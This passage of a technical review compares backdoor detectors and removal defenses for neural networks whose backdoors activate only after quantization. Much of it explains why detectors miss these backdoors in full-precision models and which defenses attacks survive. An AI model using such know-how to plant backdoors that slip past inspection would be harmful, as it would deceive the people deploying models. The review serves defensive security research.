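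The papers also do not report running a backdoored model on a phone or microcontroller. This may matter little for a finished .tflite file, because it already contains the integer weights and every device starts from the same ones. It is less certain whether the backdoor would survive on devices whose software quantizes the model again or chooses different scales, since that changes the rounding errors.

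## Can backdoor detectors find it before or after compression?

Backdoor detectors mostly find nothing in the full-precision model before compression. For the quantized model, published results range from perfect detection to none, but much of this disagreement comes from how researchers ran the tests.

### How the four detectors work

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it uses gradient descent to look for the smallest pattern that sends images of all other classes to that class. In a clean network, these patterns should all be fairly large. In a backdoored network, a small square is enough to reach the target class, so one pattern should be much smaller than the rest. The detector measures how unusual a pattern's size is with an anomaly index:

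anomaly index = (median size − size for this class) / (1.48 × typical deviation from the median)

In one backdoored ResNet-18 from *Quantization Blindspots*, the median pattern size was 282.1, the typical deviation was 15.4, and the target class's pattern size was 215.6. This formula gives an index of 2.9, which is above the cutoff of 2 and so counts as a backdoor.

MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) uses a classifier to recognize backdoored networks by their outputs, without searching for a trigger. To train the classifier, the tester first trains many clean and backdoored networks as examples. The classifier then scores any new network, and a higher score is more suspicious. Tian and colleagues trained 4,096 example networks for each combination of architecture and dataset, half of them with ordinary backdoors.

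STRIP examines input images rather than the network. It makes several copies of an image, for example 20, heavily blends other pictures into them, and compares the labels that the network assigns. The labels vary for an ordinary image, but an image with a working trigger usually keeps the attacker's label. STRIP measures this variation as entropy and treats low entropy as suspicious. It can detect a backdoor only when given an image that carries the trigger, so it is better suited to guarding a running system than to inspecting a model before release.

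ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) changes the activation of one neuron at a time to find neurons that can push the output toward a particular class. It then reconstructs a trigger from these neurons and measures how often that trigger works. Ma and colleagues used the published threshold, which treats a success rate above 88% as a sign of a backdoor.

### Detection scores before compression

Tian and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and MNTD on their full-precision models. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They preferred this measure to a fixed threshold because Neural Cleanse, at its usual threshold of 2, wrongly flagged six of their ten clean MobileNets for GTSRB.

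The table shows the AUC for ordinary backdoors and for the two quantization attacks. The distilled attack trains the model to imitate a clean one.

| Dataset and network | MNTD: ordinary | MNTD: standard | MNTD: distilled | Neural Cleanse: ordinary | Neural Cleanse: standard | Neural Cleanse: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
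| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Both detectors found ordinary backdoors more easily than dormant ones in every case except MNTD on VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, where MNTD barely worked even on ordinary backdoors. Tian and colleagues say MNTD's classifier did not train properly there, and that training was too slow for them to try many other settings.

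Each score for a quantization attack compares only five backdoored models with ten clean ones, so a detector that guesses at random would score between about 0.18 and 0.82 in 95% of tests. All twelve Neural Cleanse scores for the quantization attacks are in that range, so they are consistent with guessing. The sample is also too small to show whether the distilled attack is harder to detect than the standard one.

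Because a tester has to choose a threshold, Tian and colleagues also report how many backdoored models each detector catches when it wrongly flags at most 10% of clean ones. Neural Cleanse caught 30% of the models from the standard quantization attack and 17% from the distilled attack, compared with 87% of those with ordinary backdoors. It also usually failed to identify the target class. MNTD did better on CIFAR-10, where it caught 56% of the models from the standard attack and 48% from the distilled attack, compared with 73% of those with ordinary backdoors. Tian and colleagues write in their introduction that these backdoors are unlikely to be detected before compression. That fits the results for Neural Cleanse better than those for MNTD, and they later call both quantization attacks "relatively detectable" by MNTD on CIFAR-10.

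### Does training for compression lower the scores?

The standard attack's AUC of 0.05 on GTSRB is far below the 0.5 expected from chance. It means that MNTD scored almost every backdoored VGG-16 as less suspicious than the clean ones. A tester who knew this could flag the low-scoring models instead and catch nearly all the backdoored ones.

Tian and colleagues suspected that MNTD was detecting the training for compression rather than the backdoor. As a control, they trained five more models per setting using the standard attack's loss without the terms for triggered images. These models had no backdoor, but their training still simulated quantization. MNTD then compared them with the same ten ordinary clean models.

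| Dataset and network | Trained for quantization, no backdoor | Standard attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 0.34 | 0.31 |

On GTSRB, the harmless models scored about as low as the backdoored ones, so training for compression is enough to explain the low scores. Reversing the rule would therefore not help much in practice, because the tester would also reject harmless models made with quantization-aware training.

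The CIFAR-10 results are less clear. The backdoored ResNet-18 and MobileNet models scored higher than the harmless ones trained for quantization, so MNTD may have detected some trace of the dormant backdoor. With five models in each group, the difference could also be due to chance. A direct comparison between the backdoored models and the controls would be a better test, but the paper does not include one. Tian and colleagues say that a similar control also produced extremely low scores with Neural Cleanse, but they give no figures.

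### No working backdoor to find

Ma and colleagues ran all four detectors on full-precision models from their two-stage attack. Neural Cleanse gave eight of their nine main models an anomaly index below 2. The ninth, a ResNet-50 for MNIST, got an index of 56.9, but the detector flagged classes 8 and 4 as targets when the real target was class 0. They attribute this result to instability in the detector. A tester following the usual rule of rejecting models with an index above 2 would still have rejected this one.

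STRIP could not separate triggered images from clean ones because the labels of both varied in the same way. ABS rated the backdoored VGG-16 models as clean on all three datasets, and MNTD's AUC was 0.50.

Neural Cleanse and STRIP both look for a trigger that works. The uncompressed model has none, so these results are correct, and a more sensitive version of either method would give the same result. The tester goes wrong by assuming that the result also applies to the quantized model.

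Ma and colleagues also tested the detectors on models from the end of the attack's first stage, which contain an ordinary backdoor that works at full precision. ABS missed these backdoors too, and MNTD performed poorly on them, so the two detectors' results on dormant backdoors provide no evidence about how well those are hidden. Neural Cleanse partly passed this check. On MNIST and GTSRB, its index was above 2 for four of the six first-stage models, although for one of the four it named three wrong classes along with the right one.

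Detectors that need a working trigger cannot find these backdoors before quantization. The outcome is less certain for detectors like MNTD, which look for statistical traces and did somewhat better than chance on some of the CIFAR-10 models. Yang and colleagues make the broader claim that existing defenses cannot detect the backdoors before quantization, and Ma and colleagues say that the full-precision model bypasses all detection in principle.

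### Results after compression

Tian and colleagues repeated the MNTD test on quantized CIFAR-10 models from the distilled attack. The AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.89 for VGG-16, from 0.77 to 0.99 for ResNet-18 and from 0.87 to 1.00 for MobileNet. They did not run Neural Cleanse on these models, because rounding removes the gradients it needs.

They did run Neural Cleanse on pruned models, which remain in floating point. When the attacker had prepared for the exact pruning rate, it scored 0.78 for VGG-16, 1.00 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 for MobileNet. When the attacker had prepared for a range of rates, it scored 0.98 for ResNet-18 and 0.80 for MobileNet, but only 0.18 for VGG-16. MNTD also scored lowest on that VGG-16 model, at 0.68, and detected the pruned ResNet-18 and MobileNet models perfectly.

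Tian and colleagues conclude that testing the compressed model reliably reveals the backdoor. Their evidence for quantization comes from three settings on one dataset. They do not say whether the clean models in this comparison were quantized. If those models were at full precision, MNTD might have detected the quantization instead of the backdoor. The VGG-16 result adds to this doubt, because MNTD scored 0.89 there but only 0.60 on ordinary backdoors in the same network.

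Ma and colleagues had mixed results with Neural Cleanse. The table gives the anomaly index before and after int8 conversion.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.66 → 2.72 | 1.07 → 3.21 | 1.13 → 1.01 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.90 → 0.92 | 1.16 → 3.11 | 1.73 → 3.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 56.9 → 0.91 | 0.71 → 0.91 | 1.42 → 1.09 |

In the paper's table, four of the nine models have an index above 2 after conversion: VGG-16 on MNIST, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on GTSRB. The paper's text gives a different list, which includes ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and VGG-16 on GTSRB. The table is more believable, because the text also states that Neural Cleanse fails on the quantized ResNet-50. For some of the five missed models, the reconstructed pattern still looked similar to the real trigger, so a person inspecting the patterns might have noticed the backdoor.

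In PyTorch, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoored VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 after conversion with either backend. Its anomaly index was 1.24 at full precision, 2.57 after conversion for PC processors and 3.32 after conversion for phones.

STRIP detected the backdoor after quantization. In a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, triggered images again had much lower entropy than clean ones. Neural Cleanse had missed the backdoor in this combination of network and dataset, with an anomaly index of 0.91. Ma and colleagues say they saw the same tendency with other networks and datasets, but don't include those results.

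ABS and MNTD failed again on the quantized models. ABS gave them about the same scores as the full-precision ones, all below its threshold. MNTD's AUC was 0.47 in a test on 20 clean and 20 backdoored quantized VGG-16 models for CIFAR-10.

*Quantization Blindspots* reports the most pessimistic result, although it tested ordinary backdoors that work at every precision. It ran five defenses on two backdoored ResNet-18 models, one for CIFAR-10 and one for GTSRB. At full precision, Neural Cleanse detected both backdoors and the other four defenses detected neither. After int8 quantization, no defense detected either backdoor, although the trigger still worked on more than 99% of images. With simulated 4-bit weights, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor on GTSRB but not on CIFAR-10, where the coarse rounding had cut accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%.

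### Why do the studies disagree?

The three studies differ in almost every part of the test:

| | Tian and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | *Quantization Blindspots* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Dormant until quantization | Dormant until quantization | Ordinary |
| Datasets | CIFAR-10 | MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB | CIFAR-10, GTSRB |
| 8-bit model | PyTorch | TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile | PyTorch, dynamic quantization |
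| Decision rule | AUC, no threshold | Fixed thresholds; also AUC for MNTD | Fixed thresholds |
| Neural Cleanse at 8 bits | Not run | Flags 4 of 9 TensorFlow Lite models | Flags 0 of 2 |
| MNTD at 8 bits | AUC 0.89 to 1.00 | AUC 0.47 | Not run |

Ma and colleagues' own measurements count against their explanation for MNTD's failure, which they blame on the whole-number output format of int8 models. They trained five MNTD classifiers, and the median scores of the test models hardly changed with quantization. With one classifier the median went from 4.87 to 4.75, and with another from 13.27 to 13.37. If the output format had caused the failure, the scores should have changed much more. MNTD was also unreliable on ordinary backdoors at full precision.

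The threshold can't explain the conflict either, because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold and was still close to 0.5. Ma and colleagues set the threshold at the median score of the networks MNTD was trained on. The test models, both clean and backdoored, generally scored above it, so the detector classified everything as backdoored and its accuracy was 50%.

The test models more likely differed as a group from the networks in MNTD's training set, though nobody has tested this explanation. Ma and colleagues note that MNTD is sensitive to the architecture and the number of training epochs. Tian and colleagues trained a separate set of networks for each architecture. Ma and colleagues followed the published code and tested VGG-16 models, but did not say whether the training set also consisted of VGG-16 networks. The only setting both groups used was VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, which is also the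 one where MNTD worked poorly for Tian and colleagues at full precision.

Other work also found MNTD unreliable at full precision. In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023), MNTD misclassified close to half of the clean models and half of the backdoored ones. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) rates it the least robust of three detectors and the one that needs the most computation. That paper shares several authors with the paper by Ma and colleagues, so it is not fully independent support.

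ABS assumes that one or a few neurons carry the backdoor. Ma and colleagues say that this happens only if the attacker alters about half of the training images, and in these experiments the attacker altered 1.5%. This explanation fits ABS's failure better than their other one, which suggests that int8 activations reach the limits of their range and make harmless neurons look compromised. ABS had already missed the ordinary backdoors at full precision, so quantization isn't needed to explain its failure.

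*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* finds that Neural Cleanse becomes ineffective on deeper networks such as ResNet-101. This may explain why it missed all three quantized ResNet-50 models, but not why it missed the smaller ResNet-18 on MNIST.

### What happened to Neural Cleanse in *Quantization Blindspots*?

On the int8 model for CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse produced a pattern of the same size, 27.9, for every class. The anomaly index, which compares these sizes, therefore could not single out any class. *Quantization Blindspots* attributes this to quantization breaking the loss surface into plateaus and jumps, so that every search ends in the same poor solution, but does not test this explanation.

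A simpler explanation is that the search received no gradient from the network. Only the penalty on pattern size would then affect the result, and it shrinks every pattern equally. The resulting patterns probably did not work as triggers. The int8 network matched the full-precision one in accuracy and attack success rate to the last published digit, so a pattern of size 27.9 that worked for every class at int8 would almost certainly have worked at full precision too. But the smallest pattern the search found at full precision was nearly eight times as large.

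The 4-bit test also supports this explanation. The researchers rounded the weights but stored them as floating-point numbers, so Neural Cleanse could compute gradients as usual. It again found patterns of different sizes for different classes, and it caught the GTSRB backdoor even though 4-bit rounding is much coarser than 8-bit rounding. The obstacle at int8 was therefore probably the software format, not the loss of precision.

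The accuracy figures may be identical because PyTorch's dynamic quantization normally converts fully connected layers and leaves convolutions in floating point. In a ResNet-18, only the last layer would then become int8.

The other four defenses had already failed at full precision, so their failures are little evidence about the effect of quantization. At least three of them probably had nothing to find. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for altered images among the training data, and STRIP looks for images with a trigger, but the published protocol gives each defense only clean images. STRIP flagged a model if more than 5% of the images had an entropy below the 5th percentile for clean images, and by definition about 5% of clean images fall below that mark. The remaining defense, Fine-Pruning, is a repair method that the researchers turned into a detector by counting inactive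 neurons.

The headline result, a drop in the detection rate from 20% to 0%, therefore comes from two Neural Cleanse tests. The experiment included no clean models, so it also can't measure these defenses' false alarm rates.

### A trigger that works on only one class

In all the attacks described so far, the trigger works on images of any class. Ma and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with a source-specific backdoor, in which the white square causes only automobiles (class 1) to be misclassified as airplanes (class 0). During training, they also added the square to images of the other classes but kept the true labels, so the network learned to ignore it there.

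The two-stage attack still worked, with a success rate of 0.60% at full precision and 97.50% after quantization. The quantized model's clean accuracy was 93.3%. All four detectors missed the backdoor in both versions. In the quantized model, Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 0.96, compared with 3.11 for the same architecture and dataset when the trigger worked on every class. ABS measured a success rate of 54% for its reconstructed trigger, far below its threshold of 88%, and MNTD's AUC was 0.53. STRIP found no clear difference between triggered and clean images.

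The misses by ABS and MNTD are weak evidence that this backdoor is harder to detect, since both also missed the simpler one. Neural Cleanse fails because it looks for one small pattern that makes the model classify images of every other class as the target, and the white square no longer does that. *NTD* (2021), a paper on another detector, also describes Neural Cleanse and ABS as ineffective against source-specific backdoors. STRIP probably fails because blending other pictures into a photograph of an automobile makes it look less like an automobile, so the trigger stops working and the predicted labels vary as they do for clean images.

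This attack is harder to detect but also narrower, since the trigger has no effect on nine of the ten classes. That may not matter to an attacker who wants only one particular mistake, such as a stop sign being classified as a speed limit sign.

A tester could search for a separate pattern for every pair of source and target classes. This would take 90 searches for CIFAR-10 instead of 10, and 1,806 for GTSRB instead of 43. None of the three studies tried this. Clean networks may also have small patterns that turn one class into a similar one.

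### Should deployers test the model that will run?

Ma and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both recommend testing the model in the form in which it will run. Tian and colleagues compare the attack to a well-known software flaw in which a program checks a file and then uses it later, after someone has had a chance to change it.

*Quantization Blindspots* gives less consistent advice. It tells users to run defenses before quantization, where they work better, and also to test the exact configuration they will deploy. Testing before quantization is useful for an ordinary backdoor, whose trigger already works, but that test alone would miss a quantization-conditioned backdoor. The two recommendations are compatible if users run both tests.

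Testing the deployed form is also the only option against QURA, the attack through a tampered converter, because the full-precision model is clean. But Chen and colleagues report that they could adapt QURA to get past existing defenses, so even this test may not be enough.

When only the weights are rounded, a tester can get around the missing gradients by running Neural Cleanse on a floating-point copy of the model that keeps the rounded weights. Neural Cleanse changes the pixels of a pattern and leaves the weights alone, so rounded weights don't block its gradients, as the 4-bit test shows. Rounded activations do block them, and for models that have these, Tian and colleagues suggest using the straight-through estimator, though they did not try it.

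MNTD is less practical for a deployer because it requires thousands of trained networks for each architecture and dataset, which is far more work than training the one network the deployer wanted to download. A large repository might be able to do this for a few popular architectures.

Passing Neural Cleanse is only weak evidence that a model is safe. It missed the backdoor in five of the nine quantized TensorFlow Lite models, even though Ma and colleagues had chosen a small white square as the trigger because it is among the easiest to detect.

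## Can the user remove the backdoor?

A user who can't detect the backdoor can still try to remove it as a precaution. Rounding errors activate it, so changing those errors before conversion might be enough. Adding random noise to the weights is the easiest way to do that, but two of the 2021 groups disagree about whether it works.

### Does random noise break it?

Hong and colleagues added noise as large as the rounding errors to the weights of their backdoored ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, then quantized the model. Averaged over ten runs, the trigger still worked on 97.8% of images at 8 bits and 98.5% at 4 bits. The noise helped against their attack on accuracy only at 8 bits, where accuracy returned to 92.0%. At 4 bits, accuracy stayed at 13.1%.

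Ma and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 from their two-stage attack, and they recommend this as an easy defense. As they increased the noise, the quantized model's attack success rate fell, rose and then fell again. During the first fall, almost all the quantized weights that changed had moved by one, for example from 54 to 53 or 55. That disrupted the backdoor but hardly affected accuracy. With more noise, the trigger began to work even at full precision. Ma and colleagues think the noise cancelled the small adjustments that had taught the full-precision model to ignore the trigger, so the ordinary backdoor from the first stage came back. Even stronger noise damaged both the backdoor and the accuracy.

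Neither group explains the disagreement, but how the attacks work suggests a possible explanation, which neither has tested. In the second stage of the two-stage attack, training pushes weights away from their starting values, and a projection stops them about where they would round to a different integer. Many weights may therefore end up right beside a rounding boundary. A weight of 26.51 steps rounds to 27, but adding noise of −0.02 steps makes it round to 26. If many weights lie this close to a boundary, noise will make about half of them round each way, and the errors the attacker arranged will largely cancel.

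Hong and colleagues' attack has no such projection, so fewer of its weights should lie at a boundary. Its backdoor is also trained for several bit widths, so it already has to work under several patterns of rounding errors. The backdoor may also depend partly on the rounding of activations, which noise in the weights doesn't change.

In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested noise on both kinds of attack, using the attack of Hong and colleagues and a method that Egashira, Vero and colleagues developed for language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). The second method, like the two-stage attack, ends by repairing the full-precision model under a projection, so it appears in the table as the repair attack. Each cell lists 8-bit attack success rates, in percent, without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01.

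| Dataset and network | Repair attack | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-13 | 97.0 / 13.4 / 8.6 / 2.5 | 96.6 / 96.2 / 46.9 / 73.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 97.5 / 7.9 / 6.8 / 43.1 | 98.2 / 98.2 / 65.3 / 25.6 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 97.3 / 18.7 / 5.8 / 1.2 | 98.7 / 98.8 / 98.4 / 34.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 97.9 / 51.5 / 28.0 / 34.6 | 99.7 / 98.8 / 4.9 / 96.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 98.0 / 12.0 / 6.5 / 0.6 | 97.5 / 89.4 / 54.7 / 99.4 |

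The weakest noise cut the repair attack's success rate sharply but had almost no effect on the attack of Hong and colleagues, so the 2021 groups probably disagreed because they tested different attacks. The weakest noise had a standard deviation of 0.0001, about 1% of the widest 8-bit step in Hong and colleagues' ResNet-18. If the steps in these networks were similar, it can have changed the quantized values of only those weights that were already close to a boundary. At 4 bits, the steps are about 18 times as wide, so fewer weights should cross a boundary, and the same noise left the repair attack's success rate between 85% and 98%.

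The rebound that Ma and colleagues saw also appears in the ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, where the attack's success rate rose from 6.8% to 43.1%. Adding noise is therefore risky for users without the trigger, because they can't tell whether more noise is helping. Accuracy gives only a rough warning. The strongest noise lowered this network's accuracy by about five points, but it reduced the MobileNetV2 for Tiny ImageNet to around 1% accuracy. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points in any of these models, but it left the success rate of Hong and colleagues' attack between 4.9% and 98.4%.

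### Fine-tuning the whole model

Fine-tuning means training a finished network a little further, in this case on clean images. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of their compromised ResNet-18 on a small part of the training data. After quantization, the attack success rate was 11.0% at 8 bits and 10.3% at 4 bits, about what a clean model would score by their measure. Fine-tuning also undid the attack on accuracy, which returned to 93.4% at 8 bits and 85.7% at 4 bits.

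They suggest that their attacks push a model into an unstable region of the loss, where small changes in the weights have large effects, and that fine-tuning moves it out of that region. Their measurements support this only for some networks. The Hessian trace, which they use to indicate this instability, rose in the backdoored ResNet-18 but fell from about 6,900 to 3,400 in VGG-16.

Fine-tuning doesn't work against every attack. Li and colleagues fine-tuned full-precision ResNet-18 models for 50 epochs on 5% of the training data and then quantized them. On CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, this cut the success rate to 1.7% for Tian and colleagues' attack and to 3.1% for Hong and colleagues' attack. The two-stage attack still succeeded on 99.0% of triggered images.

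One proposed reason is that a backdoored model already fits clean images so well that fine-tuning hardly changes the relevant weights. But this should also protect one-stage attacks, which fine-tuning usually removed. Another possibility is that the two-stage model still contains most of an ordinary backdoor, masked by a small correction. Classifying clean images doesn't require that correction, so fine-tuning might undo it and bring the backdoor back at full precision, as stronger noise did in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Testing the fine-tuned model with the trigger before quantization would show whether this happens.

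More elaborate repair methods also worked poorly against the two-stage attack. I-BAU, which searches for harmful changes to the input and trains the network to resist them, left the attack with a 37.3% success rate at 8 bits on CIFAR-10. Neural attention distillation left a success rate of 6.6%, but accuracy dropped to 39.7%. Li and colleagues then tried repairing the quantized model directly, using the straight-through estimator for the gradients. The attack still succeeded 95.4% of the time after fine-tuning and 19.6% of the time after I-BAU.

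Both 2021 groups doubt that victims could retrain a model. Hong and colleagues argue that a user with enough data and computing power might not need post-training quantization, since they could train a low-bit model themselves. Ma and colleagues assume a user who lacks both computing power and expertise. The objection about computing power is weak for small networks, because fifty epochs on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images take only as much computation as two and a half passes over the full training set. Labeled images and someone who knows how to train a network are harder to obtain.

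### EFRAP: choosing which weights to round the other way

EFRAP, the defense of Li and colleagues, replaces standard rounding during conversion. It builds on their finding that reversing the rounding of weights with large errors weakens the backdoor. It processes the network one layer at a time:

1. For each weight, the software records the direction of standard rounding and the size of the error.
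2. It gives each weight a number C between 0 (round down) and 1 (round up). C starts at the weight's position between the two integers, so a weight of 26.85 steps starts at 0.85.
3. One term of the loss pushes C toward the opposite of standard rounding, in proportion to the rounding error. A weight of 26.55 steps, with an error of 0.45, gets three times the push of one at 26.85, with an error of 0.15.
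4. A second term runs calibration images through the layer and penalizes the squared difference between its outputs before and after rounding.
5. A third term, 1 − 4(C − 0.5)², is largest at C = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes every weight toward a clear decision.
6. When training ends, the software rounds up every weight with C above 0.5 and rounds the others down.

The terms in steps 3 and 4 often conflict, because step 3 breaks up the attacker's pattern of errors while step 4 keeps the roundings the network needs for its normal outputs. Adding step 4 raised the accuracy of the 4-bit two-stage model for CIFAR-10 from 51.5% to 84.4%, with an attack success rate of 1.7%.

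EFRAP needs no labels. Li and colleagues used 1% of the training images, which is 500 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny ImageNet. Quantizing a ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet took about seven minutes on one graphics card.

The table shows their results for ResNet-18 in percent. Without a defense, every attack in it succeeded on more than 96% of triggered images.

| Dataset, attack and bit width | Accuracy: standard rounding → EFRAP | Attack success after fine-tuning | Attack success with EFRAP |
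|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Tian, 8 bits | 88.6 → 91.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Tian, 4 bits | 90.3 → 90.9 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Hong, 8 bits | 91.7 → 93.3 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Hong, 4 bits | 88.6 → 92.7 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Ma, 8 bits | 85.2 → 86.5 | 99.0 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Ma, 4 bits | 81.3 → 85.2 | 98.6 | 2.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Tian, 8 bits | 56.3 → 57.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Tian, 4 bits | 50.4 → 55.3 | 94.4 | 2.4 |
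| Tiny ImageNet, Hong, 8 bits | 54.6 → 55.5 | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Hong, 4 bits | 44.2 → 54.8 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Ma, 8 bits | 55.9 → 58.5 | 97.1 | 0.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Ma, 4 bits | 47.0 → 57.5 | 95.5 | 0.6 |

EFRAP cut the attack success rate to below 5% in all twelve cases. It also cut the rate to at most 1.5% on 4-bit AlexNet, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 models with Hong and colleagues' backdoor.

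Accuracy rose in every row, by up to 10.6 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the backdoor takes up some of a low-bit network's limited capacity, and that removing it frees that capacity for the main task. A simpler explanation is that step 4 preserves accuracy better than rounding to the nearest integer does, with or without a backdoor. Running EFRAP on clean models would separate the two effects.

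The gain disappeared in the more accurate two-stage CIFAR-10 model that Li and colleagues trained with a longer first stage. At 8 bits, EFRAP reduced the model's accuracy from 92.5% to 90.5% and left an attack success rate of 7.3%. Two attack success rates have been published for the full-precision model. If the higher one, 9.2%, is correct, the trigger already had some effect before quantization, and a defense that imitates the full-precision model can't be expected to remove all of it.

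### An attacker who knows about EFRAP

Li and colleagues tried to defeat their own defense, EFRAP, in three ways. They first used the model whose backdoor works both under standard rounding and with every rounding direction reversed. EFRAP still cut the backdoor's success rate to 1.7% at 8 bits and 1.1% at 4 bits. It reverses the rounding direction of only some weights, usually between 1% and 40% of a layer, so the result resembles neither of the two patterns the attacker prepared for.

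Next, they reversed a random selection of weights at each training step, hoping to produce a backdoor that would survive any selection. They also ran EFRAP itself during training. Doing this at every step would have taken about 190 days on one graphics card, so they ran a shortened version every 50 steps. In both experiments, either EFRAP removed the backdoor or the network became too inaccurate to use, usually with less than 20% accuracy.

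These tests make EFRAP more credible, but its designers also designed the attacks. A well-funded attacker could pay for 190 days of computing. An attacker might also be able to imitate EFRAP with less computing, since EFRAP needed only about 200 of its 10,000 iterations per layer to bring the success rate below 20%.

### Correcting the activations after quantization

Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation*, proposed a repair that starts after quantization. They had noticed that quantization changes the activations of the neurons most important to the backdoor, most strongly on triggered images but also visibly on clean ones. Their method, layer-wise activation correction (LAC), adjusts the quantized network's weights one layer at a time until its outputs match those of the full-precision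 network.

LAC needs a small set of images but no labels. Images that contain the trigger make the repair faster and more stable, because the full-precision network supplies the correct activations for them too. If users have only clean images, a second module approximates this effect by slightly altering each layer's inputs. It matches their average and variance to the values that the network's normalization layers recorded during training, when the attacker also used triggered images.

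EFRAP has to control the rounding, whereas LAC can be applied after any converter. Both use the full-precision model as a reference. Yang and colleagues found that the two performed similarly in most of their tests, but LAC did clearly better against Hong and colleagues' backdoor in two 8-bit models for CIFAR-10. EFRAP left attack success rates of 47.5% in VGG-13 and 23.9% in ResNet-18, compared with 9.7% and 9.2% for LAC. For a ResNet-18 in the same setting, Li and colleagues had measured only 1.0% with EFRAP. EFRAP pushes weights toward reversed rounding and LAC doesn't, so this push may matter less to EFRAP's success than its design implies.

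### Subtracting the quantization error

The method of Yang and colleagues, QVec, appeared in June 2026. It borrows from task arithmetic, in which researchers add or subtract the weight differences between two networks to add or remove a skill. Yang and colleagues treat the change that quantization makes as a malicious skill:

δ = Q(W) − W

W′ = W − α × δ

W stands for the full-precision weights and Q(W) for the quantized ones. The user subtracts a multiple α of the change, Q(W) − W, from W and quantizes the corrected weights W′ as usual.

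With standard rounding and unchanged scales, QVec reverses the rounding of every weight whose original rounding error is larger than 0.5/(1 + α) steps. If α is 0.3, about the best value in one of their tests, this threshold is about 0.38 steps. A weight of 26.55 steps normally rounds up to 27, so δ is 0.45 steps. Subtracting 0.3 × 0.45 gives about 26.42, which rounds to 26. A weight of 26.85 steps moves only to about 26.81 and still rounds to 27. QVec does almost the same thing as the experiment that led to EFRAP, but without EFRAP's check on each layer's outputs.

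Yang and colleagues compared the three defenses. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent. The QVec results are for corrected models that had to keep at least 95% of their previous accuracy.

| Dataset, network and bit width | Attack | No defense | EFRAP | LAC | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18, 8 bits | Repair | 60.3 / 98.0 | 58.4 / 0.3 | 59.6 / 0.5 | 59.0 / 0.0 |
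| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18, 8 bits | Hong | 60.3 / 99.7 | 61.0 / 6.8 | 61.0 / 7.3 | 56.6 / 1.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18, 4 bits | Repair | 58.8 / 96.6 | 56.9 / 2.3 | 57.6 / 1.6 | 57.0 / 10.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18, 4 bits | Hong | 58.4 / 99.0 | 58.8 / 2.9 | 58.7 / 0.3 | 55.1 / 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2, 8 bits | Repair | 93.6 / 97.3 | 92.3 / 0.5 | 92.3 / 0.5 | 90.6 / 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2, 8 bits | Hong | 86.4 / 96.7 | 88.3 / 1.3 | 88.2 / 1.3 | 89.0 / 5.2 |
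| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2, 4 bits | Repair | 92.9 / 97.3 | 88.8 / 5.4 | 89.0 / 5.4 | 87.5 / 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2, 4 bits | Hong | 67.9 / 97.9 | 85.1 / 1.5 | 85.5 / 1.3 | 79.6 / 11.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2, 8 bits | Repair | 46.7 / 98.0 | 47.1 / 4.2 | 47.1 / 3.6 | 46.0 / 0.7 |
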